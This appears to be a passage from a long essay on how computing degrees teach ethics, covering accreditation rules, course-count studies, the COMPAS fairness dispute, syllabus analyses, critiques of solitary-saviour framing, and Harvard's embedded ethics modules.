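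The criteria for 2026–27 and the draft for AI degrees do not include AI safety as a field, and neither mentions alignment, loss of control or catastrophic harm. The document's only references to safe practice are in a rule about maintaining and using laboratory equipment. A lecturer could teach AI safety under "Ethics and responsible AI", and an evaluator would presumably accept it, but would have no grounds to object if the lecturer covered only bias and privacy.

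### The ACM and IEEE guidelines

Professional societies can be more detailed because their guidelines are only advice. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body, revise a model computer science curriculum about once a decade. The 1991 edition was the first to formally recognise that undergraduates need to study social and ethical issues. ACM's *Society, Ethics and Professionalism (SEP)* (2022), a draft for the latest revision, reprints the 1991 reasoning that future practitioners had to be able to foresee how a new product would affect the people and institutions around it, and to understand their own responsibility and what might follow if the product failed. This reasoning also describes Lena's problem fairly well.

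The guidelines also give classroom hours for each subject, so the hours given to ethics can be tracked over time.

| Edition | Core hours on society, ethics and the profession | All core hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 11 | 271 | 4% |
| 2001 | 16 | 280 | 6% |
| 2013 | 16 | 308 | 5% |
| 2023 (CS2023) | 18 | 270 | 7% |

The 2013 figures include 11 hours for every student and 5 for nearly every student. CS2023, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also sponsored, adds 14 further hours for programmes that want to cover the area in depth. In the guidelines, the subject has grown slowly from a small base. The ImpactCS project to spread ethics across the curriculum took place between the first two editions, but the hours alone aren't enough to tell whether it influenced the increase.

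Much of this time goes to subjects other than ethics in the narrow sense. The 2022 draft has 17 hours in its first tier, which is meant for every student. Two of those hours are for methods of ethical analysis, two are for professional ethics, and two are for professional communication, including how to write technical documentation. The rest go to subjects such as privacy, intellectual property, computer crime, sustainability, and justice and diversity.

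The topics that best fit Lena's decision are in the draft's second tier, which has 14 hours. They include whistleblowing, the tension between getting a product to market and keeping up professional standards, and how to raise an ethical concern in writing. The draft requires only "familiarity" with the first two, the lowest of its three levels of mastery, so students would know that such conflicts arise but might not have practised resolving one. By contrast, the first tier includes the trade-offs between two technical methods of running a cryptocurrency, which may reflect what was in the news when the committee was writing.

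The committee was firmer than ABET about how to teach these topics. It suggested one required course together with ethical material in technical courses, and considered it "explicitly against the spirit of these recommendations" to offer only a standalone course. It reasoned that some topics fit badly into technical courses and need their own course, but it shared the worry that a separate course alone sets ethics apart from technical work.

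CS2023 has no unit on AI safety, alignment or existential risk. Its AI section requires an overview of how AI affects society, covering ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy and the use of training data, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. "Human autonomy and oversight" is the closest of these to AI safety, but a lecturer could use it to discuss either systems that resist correction or legal rules about automated decisions. The guidelines therefore explicitly include the risk of unfair treatment, while coverage of loss of control depends on the lecturer's interests. The general material on reliability and professional liability continues the older framing of risk as malfunction, which teachers had taught with the Therac-25.

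### The British approach

In Britain, BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, accredits computing degrees as part of the route to chartered professional status. It requires accredited degrees to cover what it calls legal, social, ethical and professional issues, and it expects departments to assess students on them. Like ABET, it lets departments teach these issues in a separate module or across the degree.

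BCS has traditionally expected graduates to recognise these issues and to be guided by appropriate professional, ethical and legal practice. The phrase "be guided by" is closer to describing conduct than ABET's "informed judgments". But BCS also has to rely on what a department can show before students leave, so in practice it uses assignments, exams and project reports, much as ABET does.

### Why the counts disagree

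Three studies have counted how many programmes require ethics, and their results are confusing at first. Michael Quinn published the first study in 2006, Weichert and colleagues the second in 2025, and Barkhuff and Zegura the most recent, *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, in 2026.

| | Quinn | Weichert and colleagues | Barkhuff and Zegura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 50 accredited US programmes | 250 universities in 33 countries | 100 US programmes, chosen at random |
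| What counted | A required ethics course taught by the department | A required standalone course on computing ethics | Any required computing ethics, standalone or inside another course |
| Result | 55% | 33% | 55% |

Quinn's figure comes from programmes that had chosen to meet ABET's criteria, so one would expect it to be high. A further 15% of his sample required an ethics course from another department. Weichert and colleagues call the sample unrepresentative because it consists mainly of smaller public universities, with only 40% in R1, the top American category for research activity. The objection is fair if the figure is applied to all American universities, but weaker if it is applied only to accredited programmes, since Quinn drew his sample from those and smaller public universities may be the ones that seek accreditation.

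Weichert and colleagues searched the websites of 250 universities to see whether their degrees included a computing ethics course. The sample comprised the 148 universities in the top 200 of the commercial QS computer science ranking whose degree requirements they could read in English, plus 102 other American R1 universities. A third of the universities (33.2%) required a computing ethics course, 5.6% let students use one to meet a specific requirement, 14.8% offered one as an ordinary elective, and 46.4% offered none.

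They did not count general engineering ethics courses or courses in which ethics was one topic among many. The 46.4% is therefore the share of universities without a standalone course. Some of those universities may teach a good deal of ethics, since one that taught it only within its technical courses, even in all of them, would still be included.

Requirements also varied by location. In the sample, 58 of the 145 American universities (40%) required a course, including 45% of the public ones and 26% of the private ones. Elsewhere, 24% required a course and 62% offered none. Weichert and colleagues suggest that degrees outside the United States have less room for one because many last three years and allow few electives. The count may also understate teaching at the 17 British universities in the sample, because a British degree could satisfy BCS through material in several modules and still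 be counted as offering no course.

Barkhuff and Zegura's study is the best guide to American computer science programmes as a whole. They sampled at random from all four-year programmes at public and non-profit institutions, including the small colleges that the other studies mostly missed. Their sample of 100 programmes gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They found that accreditation and research classification were strongly associated with requiring ethics. They call these factors drivers, but departments that seek accreditation may already have been keener on professional education.

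Differences in definition and sample explain much of the puzzle. The 40% for American universities in the Weichert sample is not very far from Barkhuff and Zegura's 55%, given that the second figure includes embedded teaching. Quinn's 55% matches Barkhuff and Zegura's by coincidence, because Quinn applied a narrower definition to a group more likely to require ethics, while Barkhuff and Zegura applied a broader one to everyone. The match is therefore not evidence of whether anything changed in twenty years.

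Surveys of teachers help explain why the share isn't higher. Weichert and colleagues report that 36% of the 61 universities in a European survey by Stavrakakis and colleagues taught no computer ethics. Among those that taught none, 73% blamed a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise. In a mostly American survey of nearly 140 instructors by Smith and colleagues, 40% agreed that ethics takes students' attention away from core computing courses. The invitation mentioned ethics, so instructors who dislike the subject were probably less likely to reply, and the true figure could be higher.

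Weichert and colleagues doubt that universities without an ethics course fully meet ABET's ethics outcome, and suggest that ABET should require ethics content as explicitly as it requires algorithms. Their data do not fully support the doubt, because they did not separate accredited degrees from the rest, and ABET allows departments to meet the outcome without a separate course. The suggestion still has some merit, because a minimum would stop a department from meeting the outcome with a single assignment. But it would also partly bring back the old content rules, and unless ABET counted ethics taught within other courses, it might push departments into the isolated course that the ACM committee advised against. Requiring a certain number of hours anywhere in the degree would avoid that problem, though it would take evaluators more work to check.

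### University rank and the recruits of AI companies

The Weichert study found that, among the 43 American universities in the QS top 200, higher-ranked universities were less likely to require a computing ethics course. Those that required one had an average rank of 120, compared with 80 for those that offered one without requiring it and 65 for those that offered none.

The published averages imply that only about ten of the 43 universities required a course, so two or three departments could change the figure of 120 considerably. In a simpler comparison, Weichert and colleagues report that 14 of the 26 universities in the top 100 offered no course (54%), against 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200 (29%). Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a one in eight chance of a gap at least this large if rank made no difference, so the evidence is suggestive but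 not strong.

The link with rank may also have innocent explanations. Prestigious universities may be more likely to teach ethics inside technical courses, as Harvard does, and the study did not count such teaching. Some rely on requirements set outside the department. At Stanford, a course on ethics, public policy and technological change satisfies a requirement of the engineering school. Private universities in the sample also tended to make the course optional, which could produce a link with rank if private universities rank higher. A department that attracts students easily may see little benefit in accreditation, and without accreditation it would not have to meet ABET's ethics outcome.

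If leading AI companies recruit heavily from the highest-ranked American departments, their new engineers may be less likely than other computer science graduates to have taken a compulsory ethics course. This is a plausible guess, but the study contains no information about employers. Also, many AI researchers studied abroad, or took their first degree in mathematics or physics, where computing requirements do not apply. Others took an ethics course by choice. At Carnegie Mellon, for instance, "Ethics and Policy Issues in Computing" is one of several ways to meet a requirement. Students who choose it may already differ from those who don't, which makes the course's effect hard to judge.

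Some individual universities are also exceptions to the pattern. Georgia Tech, where Barkhuff and Zegura work, has a highly ranked computing college and requires its undergraduates to take one ethics course.

Graduate degrees may not fill the gap. Many research posts at AI companies go to people with a master's degree or a doctorate, and an article from Georgia Tech describes obstacles to teaching ethics to graduate students. Some lecturers believe undergraduate courses have already covered the subject well enough, and lecturers often do not know what ethics training their graduate students have had. A student could therefore go from a first degree that offered no ethics course to a graduate programme whose staff assume she took one.

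## 2016 to 2021: courses turn to bias and fairness

Accreditation rules let lecturers choose their own cases, and from 2016 many took them from the news. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black people. In 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had collected data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That year journalists also revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage.

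*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) recounts these scandals and how they led many people in universities and industry to conclude that engineers lacked training in ethics. Four foundations gave $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to embed ethics in undergraduate computer science, and two academic conferences on the ethics and fairness of computing first met in February 2018. The conclusion was open to doubt even then, because Cambridge Analytica got its data through a lax Facebook privacy policy, and the engineers who wrote Facebook's software may have had little say in that policy, whatever their training.

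### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gave each defendant a risk score based on a questionnaire and their criminal record. ProPublica compared scores from one Florida county with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because they rested on different measures of accuracy.

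In a hypothetical example, a program labels 100 defendants from each of two groups as high or low risk, and a researcher later checks which of them the police arrested again.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 30 |
| High risk and arrested again | 36 (60% of 60) | 18 (60% of 30) |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Low risk and arrested again | 12 (30% of 40) | 21 (30% of 70) |
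| Not arrested again | 52 | 61 |
| Not arrested again, but labelled high risk | 24 (46% of 52) | 12 (20% of 61) |

The company can point out that its labels mean the same thing for both groups, since 60% of the people it calls high risk in each group are arrested again. But among people who were not arrested again, 46% in Group A had been labeled high risk, compared with 20% in Group B. Group B also benefited more from the opposite error. The program gave a low-risk label to 21 of the 39 people in Group B who were arrested again, but to only 12 of the 48 in Group A.

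Better programming would not remove the conflict. Suppose that a share *p* of a group goes on to another arrest, that the program misses a share *m* of those people, and that a share *v* of its high-risk labels turn out to be correct. In a group of *N* people, the program then gives *p*(1 − *m*)*N* correct high-risk labels, and for each correct one it gives (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who stay out of trouble gives the rate of false alarms, *f*:

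*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, *f* must be higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the program's high-risk labels are never wrong. Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2016. A court could equalise the false alarms by setting a higher bar for labelling members of Group A, but then two people with the same risk could get different labels because they belonged to different groups.

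The case suits a computing class because ProPublica published its data, so students can calculate the error rates themselves and then have to say which error matters more when someone's liberty is at stake. A good lecturer can also raise questions that the arithmetic does not settle. Police may arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, in which case *p* partly measures policing. A class that spends its hour choosing between two definitions of fairness may also never ask whether courts should use such scores at all. In *Oh No, Not Another Trolley!*, Williams, Smarr and colleagues (2022) argue that some systems may be unethical whether or not they are fair.

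### Counting what the courses taught

In November 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in the *New York Times* that academics were "asleep at the wheel" on the ethics of technology. Many academics who already taught the subject disagreed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, opened a public spreadsheet where anyone could list a course on the subject. *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2022) found 259 courses on the list in January 2021, and Green later put the number above 300. Green takes the list as a sign that mainstream computer science had stopped ignoring ethics. That is probably right, but the list also grew when people who had taught the subject for years heard about it and added their courses.

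Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard used the spreadsheet in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020). They read 115 syllabuses for standalone courses, most of them American, and sorted the contents by hand into 15 topics. A course could count under more than one topic. Law and policy appeared in 66 courses (57%), philosophy in 61 (53%), inequality and justice in 59 (51%), and AI and algorithms in 55 (48%).

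The same three researchers then looked at AI in more detail in *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), which studied 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities. Two researchers read the schedules, reading lists and course descriptions, agreed on a set of categories, and recorded which ones each course covered.

| Category | Share of the 31 courses | Some of what it included |
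|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | Discrimination, fairness, gender |
| Automation and robots | 71% | Job losses, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons |
| Law and policy | 55% | Who should regulate AI, predictive policing |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | Human responsibility, existential threat from AI |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | Filter bubbles, propaganda, targeted advertising |
| Privacy | 32% | Cambridge Analytica, surveillance of employees |
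| Future of AI | 26% | Superintelligence, the future of human jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | The rise of AI, theories of intelligence |

Most of the courses with reading lists assigned news articles. To teach bias, lecturers commonly used the examples of a program said to detect sexual orientation from photographs, a Google product that labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and COMPAS. Only one course mentioned accessibility for disabled people, and none mentioned the environmental impact of computing. Garrett and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that the percentages are not a strong signal of importance. The gap between bias and privacy is wide enough that it probably still reflects some difference in importance, though privacy often came up in classes on other topics.

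Students who never chose an ethics course were taught much less about ethics. Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues (2019) looked for any mention of topics such as privacy, fairness or bias in all 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 highest-ranked American computer science departments. Garrett and colleagues report that Saltz's team found such a topic in only 12% of the technical courses, even counting doubtful cases. The same study also gives a figure of 19% (36 of 186), which includes courses devoted to ethics. Many of the documents were short catalogue descriptions, so some lecturers may have discussed ethics without listing it.

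Garrett and colleagues examined 20 technical courses that listed an ethical topic. Most left it until the last two classes, and one planned to discuss ethics only "if time allows". Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics, and lecturers may often have taught them as mathematics. Three courses, for example, covered differential privacy, a technique for limiting what a system reveals about any individual in its data. Some technical courses therefore taught the risk of unfair treatment by AI narrowly, as a property of a model that an engineer can measure and adjust.

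Javed and colleagues wanted a wider sample and a method that relied less on human coders' judgment. They took 123 AI-related courses from Fiesler's spreadsheet and searched for others outside the regions it covered well, which gave them 166 courses at 105 universities. They then ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The model does not label the groups, so two experts named each one after inspecting its words. Five groups were administrative, with words such as "grade" and "plagiarism". The experts named the other five "media and society", "philosophy", "responsibility", "data security", and "applications".

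Humanities courses gave the most space to media and society, law courses to data security, and computer science courses to responsibility, meaning designing systems responsibly. Javed and colleagues conclude that universities were training future engineers, lawyers and social scientists in separate "silos". They also report differences between continents, but 116 of the courses were from North America, 33 from Europe, 11 from Asia and 6 from elsewhere, so a few Asian lecturers could have changed the result for Asia.

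These studies are also less independent than they look, because several drew on Fiesler's spreadsheet. It supplied every course in the 2020 study of general courses, an unstated share of the 31 AI ethics courses, and about three quarters of the courses in the topic model. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that it probably over-represents instructors who are active on social media and happy to share their materials. This makes it good evidence of what enthusiasts taught, but much weaker evidence of what a typical student heard. Saltz and colleagues did not rely on volunteers, but they covered only prestigious departments. In *The Place of Ethics in Computer Science Education*, Große-Bölting, Scheppach and Mühling used the official module handbooks of 67 German universities and found that ethics was missing from computer science degrees or had only a very small place in them.

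### What the categories hide

None of these studies shows how many courses covered catastrophic risks from AI. Garrett and colleagues filed the existential threat from AI under philosophy, together with human dignity and the meaning of life. They filed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under the future of AI, together with jobs. The 26% for that category is therefore not the share of courses that covered superintelligence. Some of those eight courses may have discussed only jobs, and a course outside the category may have spent a philosophy class on human extinction. The researchers also left out of their description any category found in fewer than five courses.

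The 2020 study of general courses had 15 topic categories, but none specifically for the safety of computer systems. Teaching about the Therac-25, the radiation machine that killed patients, might have been counted under professional ethics or under no recognisable topic, so lecturers may still have been teaching the case. Fiesler's spreadsheet even listed a 2018 course at Columbia University called "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy". But the researchers built their categories from what instructors wrote, so the lack of a safety category suggests that few lecturers used safety as a main heading.

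For *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) also used Fiesler's spreadsheet, and they noted which books came up most. Courses in the humanities and social sciences often assigned Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. Computer science courses often assigned standard ethics textbooks and *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control. The computer science readings generally treated ethical problems as matters of engineering responsibility or of controlling systems with unintended effects. Students in some of these courses were therefore already encountering the idea of losing control of AI, though Raji and colleagues do not say how many, and a lecturer may assign a book to criticise it.

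Fairness was not one of the topic model's five topics, and "bias" appeared only among the leading words for data security, next to "legal" and "algorithm". Yet many of the courses came from the same spreadsheet as those studied by Garrett and colleagues, who found that nearly all covered bias. This is probably because a topic model relies on words that distinguish some documents from others, and a word that occurs in most documents does little to distinguish them. Javed and colleagues give the same reason why "ethics" did not emerge as a topic in a collection of ethics courses.

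Even when researchers counted classes on bias, they grouped very different classes under that label. A student in such a class can learn to compare false-alarm rates between two groups without learning why the groups have different arrest rates. A contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) read ten complete syllabuses for undergraduate ethics courses in American computer science departments and found that eight had no class on race. One of the other two treated race as a question of workforce diversity in computing. Ten syllabuses are too few for a percentage, but the finding fits that of Andrews and colleagues, who noticed that the word "justice" was uncommon in later courses on fairness.

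### Did fairness replace ethical theory?

The courses of the 1980s and 1990s often opened with ethical theory, which may have become less prominent as courses turned to fairness. Ruth Starkman, a lecturer at Stanford, writes in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) that for 30 years, until 2015, she asked students to apply general frameworks to computing problems. She still values the exercise, but thinks students also need quantitative methods for judging whether an AI system is ethical. The AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues studied seem to fit this pattern, since only two of the 31 named a traditional theory such as utilitarianism.

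General courses on technology ethics don't fit this pattern. Philosophy appeared in 53% of them, slightly more often than inequality and justice did. Philosophers probably didn't teach most of these courses, since philosophy departments hosted only 31 of the 254 courses that Raji and colleagues took from the later version of the spreadsheet. In the topic model, philosophy made up about the same share of the content in computer science courses (19%) as in humanities courses (18%). The philosophy topic was loose and included words such as "robot" and "future", but Javed and colleagues say the syllabuses behind it often covered utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics.

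Some courses on the spreadsheet still used the older philosophical material. A 2017 course at the University of Chile covered idealism, realism, pragmatism and existentialism, the same four outlooks that Martin and Holz had taught to first-year students in 1990. At Boise State University in 2019, first-year students used marking schemes based on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* to analyse fairness in current events, including ProPublica's report on COMPAS. They then had to propose remedies for individuals, organisations and whole systems.

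Published accounts of teaching do not show a decline in theory either. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers from 1983 to 2022 that described ethics teaching in computing courses. Only 41 defined ethics, and five of those did so through several ethical theories. One of the five dates from the 1990s, one from the 2000s, two from the 2010s and one from 2022. These numbers are too small and too evenly spread to show that other topics replaced theory. Lecturers who write papers may also be unusual, and some probably taught theory without defining ethics by it.

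The available evidence suggests that general courses added fairness and kept teaching ethical theory. Lecturers in the newer courses on AI ethics named the theories much less often, although 45% of those courses still covered some philosophy or morality. Confirming whether fairness was added to theory or replaced it would require a set of syllabuses from the 1990s coded with the same categories as those from 2020, and nobody has published one.

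### The objection about solitary saviours

Some critics thought the new courses could make matters worse. Raji and colleagues argue that harm from technology is usually a collective failure. Sales staff, executives and others make many of the decisions that lead to it, sometimes without telling the engineers what their work is for. Preventing it therefore requires experts in law, business and social science, as well as the people whom the technology affects. A condensed ethics course that computer scientists design for other computer scientists implies instead that a well-meaning engineer can fix the problem. Raji and colleagues think this encourages engineers to see themselves as a "solitary saviour". The ideal graduate becomes an "ethical unicorn", a programmer who can supposedly handle both the technical and the social side of the work. In practice, they argue, this person handles the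 social side badly and displaces others who could have done it well.

They compare this with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907. An official inquiry blamed individual engineers, above all Theodore Cooper, but a later study of the organisations involved pointed to confused contracts. Explanations of the Therac-25 accidents also shifted from one programmer's mistake to the company's decisions. On this view, a course that teaches each student to be more careful does not prepare them for failures caused by how organisations work.

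Raji and colleagues drew their evidence from 254 courses at 132 universities. They found only five that mixed students or teachers from different disciplines, and only one that taught methods from the humanities and social sciences to supplement computational ones. None of the courses listed a discussion of the limits of its own discipline, and few if any assigned a textbook by co-authors from different fields. But Raji and colleagues could read the full syllabus for only 84 of the courses. For the other 170, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that something wasn't taught or assigned.

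This is fairly good evidence that disciplines taught AI ethics separately, but not of how students came to see themselves, because the researchers did not ask any students. Raji and colleagues cite a 1991 article from a journal of moral education for the claim that ethics teaching makes no noticeable difference to what students do after they leave. That article appeared long before courses on AI ethics were common. They add that scandals keep happening, but they also argue that scandals are more often collective failures than individual ones. If so, many would continue even if the teaching improved every engineer's judgment.

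In Raji and colleagues' figures, computer science, engineering and mathematics departments hosted 44% of the courses. The share rises to 65% if one adds the 54 courses in information and library science, which they group with the humanities and social sciences. The figures therefore fit the picture of computer scientists mostly teaching one another only if those 54 courses count as computing.

Green makes a related objection, more about power than expertise. Individual engineers can seldom change a company's strategy, and those who protest often resign or lose their place on the project. Green credits the most notable improvements to collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars. Lena, the invented practitioner, could refuse to sign off on a model, and her manager could just ask someone else. But before workers can act together, they have to notice that something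 is wrong and agree on what it is, and a course can help with both. Green's objection therefore supports teaching students how organisations make decisions more than it supports teaching them less ethics.

Another doubt is whether the people who do responsible AI work have backgrounds in computer science. If many do not, adding ethics to technical degrees may fail to produce the skills employers need. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a study of roles and skills in the field, examines this question and discusses the criticism of "ethical unicorns".

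*Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education* (Goetze, 2023) is the most direct reply to Raji and colleagues. Goetze agrees that courses should not rank technical skills above ethical ones, but finds their call for "transversal" teaching obscure, since it draws on several disciplines yet is supposed to differ from interdisciplinary teaching. Goetze prefers a scale of how closely people from different fields work together, and illustrates it with philosophers and data scientists interested in biased data. In multidisciplinary work, they work on separate parts and compare results. In interdisciplinary work, they share a project but keep their own methods. In transdisciplinary work, they merge their methods, so that a system would not count as technically sound unless it was also responsible to use.

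Goetze wants computing to move towards the last of these. Computing is already a field of specialists who work in teams, and nobody expects one engineer to master all of it, so graduates would not all need to be experts in both computing and ethics. Every graduate would have some basic skill in ethics, a few would specialise in it, and each would know enough about the others' work to talk to them. This deals well with the worry about expertise, but much less well with Green's worry, since a team of specialists can also lack the authority to delay a product.

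Brown and colleagues write that ethics teaching in computing should not replace or devalue the study of ethics in philosophy, law and the social sciences. They see it as a way to help people in different disciplines understand one another. That is what teachers intend, but students may still take away a different message. Brown and colleagues also distinguish micro-ethics, which concerns an individual's decisions, from macro-ethics, which concerns the wider effects of a field. A course that covers both is less likely to suggest that an individual engineer's good conduct is enough.

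Raji and colleagues recommend joint projects for students from different departments and case studies that show what each profession contributed. They want syllabuses to name the people involved besides engineers, from regulators to the people a system affects, and they suggest inviting people who have lived with unjust algorithms to speak. They also want students to discuss what their own discipline's methods leave out.

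Some teachers already do part of this. For *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*, Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 instructors about a method in which students work out how an AI system affects different groups and design it with those groups' needs in mind. This is close to what Raji and colleagues recommend, but a student who imagines what a rejected job applicant needs, without ever meeting one, may still be playing the saviour. Stanford's course on ethics, public policy and technological change addresses the problem of expertise by dividing the teaching among professors from each field. Students write a philosophy paper, a policy memo and a program.

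Teachers seem to favour this kind of cooperation. Georgia Tech reports that Grace Barkhuff surveyed more than 300 educators and found that computer scientists usually teach the ethics in computing courses, but that the educators preferred teams from several disciplines. The obstacle may therefore be money and staff time more than disagreement about what is best. Goetze accepts that some smaller colleges may have no philosopher, and wants better-resourced institutions to help them, perhaps by training computer science lecturers to teach ethics modules. Goetze has taught a separate ethics course and thinks one is worth running where ethics can't be better integrated.

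## 2017 to 2026: ethics modules inside technical courses

Harvard's attempt to integrate ethics into computing began with two optional courses, "Privacy and Technology" and "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges." Each had room for 24 to 36 students and drew 140 to 150 applicants. The teachers noticed that even students who were serious about ethics lost sight of it once they had a technical design task. *Embedded EthiCS* gives this as a reason for teaching ethics inside technical courses.

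Alison Simmons, the philosopher who founded the programme with the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, told Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) that she worried, as many did, that a separate course sets ethics apart from technical work. The founders also wanted students to form the habit of looking for ethical questions unprompted. Grosz and colleagues predicted that meeting such questions in course after course would have a "compounding effect" that built this habit, though they did not expect any single module to produce an ethical designer.

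Like a separate course, a module can set ethics apart if a visitor teaches it for an hour and nobody grades the work. The pilot's survey referred to "the ethics guest lecture". Many of the students who spoke to a columnist for The Harvard Crimson (2023) thought the programme had limited reach and came second to the course content. The pilot's teachers concluded that the course's lecturer should attend the session, mention ethics at other times, and make the assignment count towards the grade. Grading isn't always possible. Harvard Embedded EthiCS (2023) describes a module on a pedestrian killed by a driverless car that ended with a short written reflection because the course had no room for another graded assignment.

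### One module from topic to assignment

In spring 2023, Harvard's upper-level machine learning course included a module on racial bias in healthcare, written by Michael Pope, one of the programme's philosophers. These philosophers are advanced doctoral students or postdoctoral fellows. The philosopher chooses a topic with the course's lecturer, ideally before term, to allow time to learn the technical material. The philosopher then leads the class and designs the assignment.

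*Bias in Machine Learning Design* (Pope, 2024) describes a module for students who were already learning to predict outcomes from data. Pope therefore used an example of a prediction that had gone wrong, from a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the program underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers wanted to find the sickest people but trained it to predict who would cost the most. American healthcare spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier, even though race was not an input.

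Pope first asked the students which data they would use to find the patients in greatest need. Working in pairs, they discussed insurance claims, health records and a government list of social factors that affect health, such as housing and education, then shared their ideas with the class. A student who wanted housing data had to weigh a better prediction against patients' privacy. The exercise was supposed to put students in the designers' position before they knew how the program had turned out, although the headline of the assigned news article mentioned the racial bias.

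The class then discussed how the designers could have reduced the bias by predicting something other than cost. Pope also wanted students to consider whether developers can be responsible for a harm they did not intend and only partly caused. A second case, on the crime-prediction program PredPol, came at the end. The healthcare discussion was long, and Pope suggests that teachers with little time leave the second case out.

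For the assignment, students advised a fictional drug company that wanted a model for testing a treatment for a devastating disease. They chose predictors, compared regression models for efficiency and uncertainty, and looked for ways patient recruitment might distort the trial. Because the case was new, their answers could have shown whether they were able to apply what they had learned. Pope reports very positive feedback but not how well the students did.

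The module presents risk as unfair treatment in a way that suits engineers, because the harm comes from a choice of variable and a designer can choose a different one. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, a 2025 paper on course design, objects that teaching so closely tied to its context gives students no general ethical framework for other cases. The objection applies to Lena, whose class on hiring software taught her to ask where the training data came from. That question is of limited use with a model that might help a novice make a weapon. Harvard's modules do try to teach concepts from moral philosophy that apply to other cases, but a single class has time for only a few.

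### How the model spread

The Harvard programme started in 2017 with four courses and one graduate student. By spring 2023 it had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, helped other universities do the same. It and three other funders ran the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which provided the $3.5 million for embedding ethics between 2018 and 2020. Northeastern University in Boston built its modules with Mozilla's support. Stanford worked with the Harvard group to launch its own programme for core undergraduate courses.

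The University of Toronto began a pilot in 2020 that reached 400 students in its first year. The university's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations* reports more than 8,000 enrolments in 2023–24 in computer science alone. Another Toronto page splits these into just under 5,000 enrolments in courses with modules and about 3,200 in other programme activities. These are counts of enrolments, so a student who took two such courses is counted twice.

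Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) reports that Harvard also helped the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, and that nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions have piloted ethics programmes focused on AI. Matthew Kopec, the programme's director, says the founders had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to give up class time. Since ChatGPT appeared, he says, lecturers have asked for more modules than the programme can supply. He recommends modules partly because a university can introduce them without hiring staff or waiting for approval of a new course.

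Eight of the fourteen courses in Harvard's pilot had modules on privacy, fairness or equal opportunity. Modules have since covered a wider range of subjects. Harvard students of computer security have discussed whether a company may hack a hacker to recover stolen data. Students of AI planning studied a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car, which dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. The case presents the risk as a malfunction, as the Therac-25 case did for earlier students. In Toronto, a course on video game design has a module on addiction, and one on software design covers accessibility and theories of disability.

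Harvard's introductory course, CS50, is too large for a full discussion, so its teachers put short explanations and questions into the problem sets. For instance, students who had just written a program to recover deleted files had to describe how recovering them might violate someone's privacy. David Malan, who teaches the course, says graduates often don't feel able to question what a manager asks them to do, and he wants students to think about such situations in advance. A few questions in a problem set are a small step towards influencing how graduates act at work.

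### The missing theory courses

Dougherty sorted the modules in Harvard's public collection from 2017 to 2023 by field. Every major undergraduate field had at least one except the theory of computing, which studies what computers can compute and how much time or memory a problem needs. Dougherty also found no published module built around a central theorem of the theory of computing, though he did not search exhaustively. The CS2023 guidelines recommend ethics across the curriculum but give no specific advice for theory courses.

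The size of the gap depends on what counts as theory. Harvard's pilot listed a course on fairness and privacy in data analysis as theory, and Toronto teaches fairness and distributive justice in a theoretical algorithms course. Dougherty uses the term for courses on automata, formal languages, computability and complexity. These courses are a hard test for the embedding argument, because if ethics is part of all computing, it should appear in them too.

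Lecturers usually say that theory is too abstract for ethics, that mathematics is neutral, or that the course is already full. Dougherty replies that abstracting means choosing what to keep and what to leave out, and that theorists themselves study privacy and fairness. He proposes a "post theorem pause" of ten to fifteen minutes, in which the lecturer asks what a result means for a real system.

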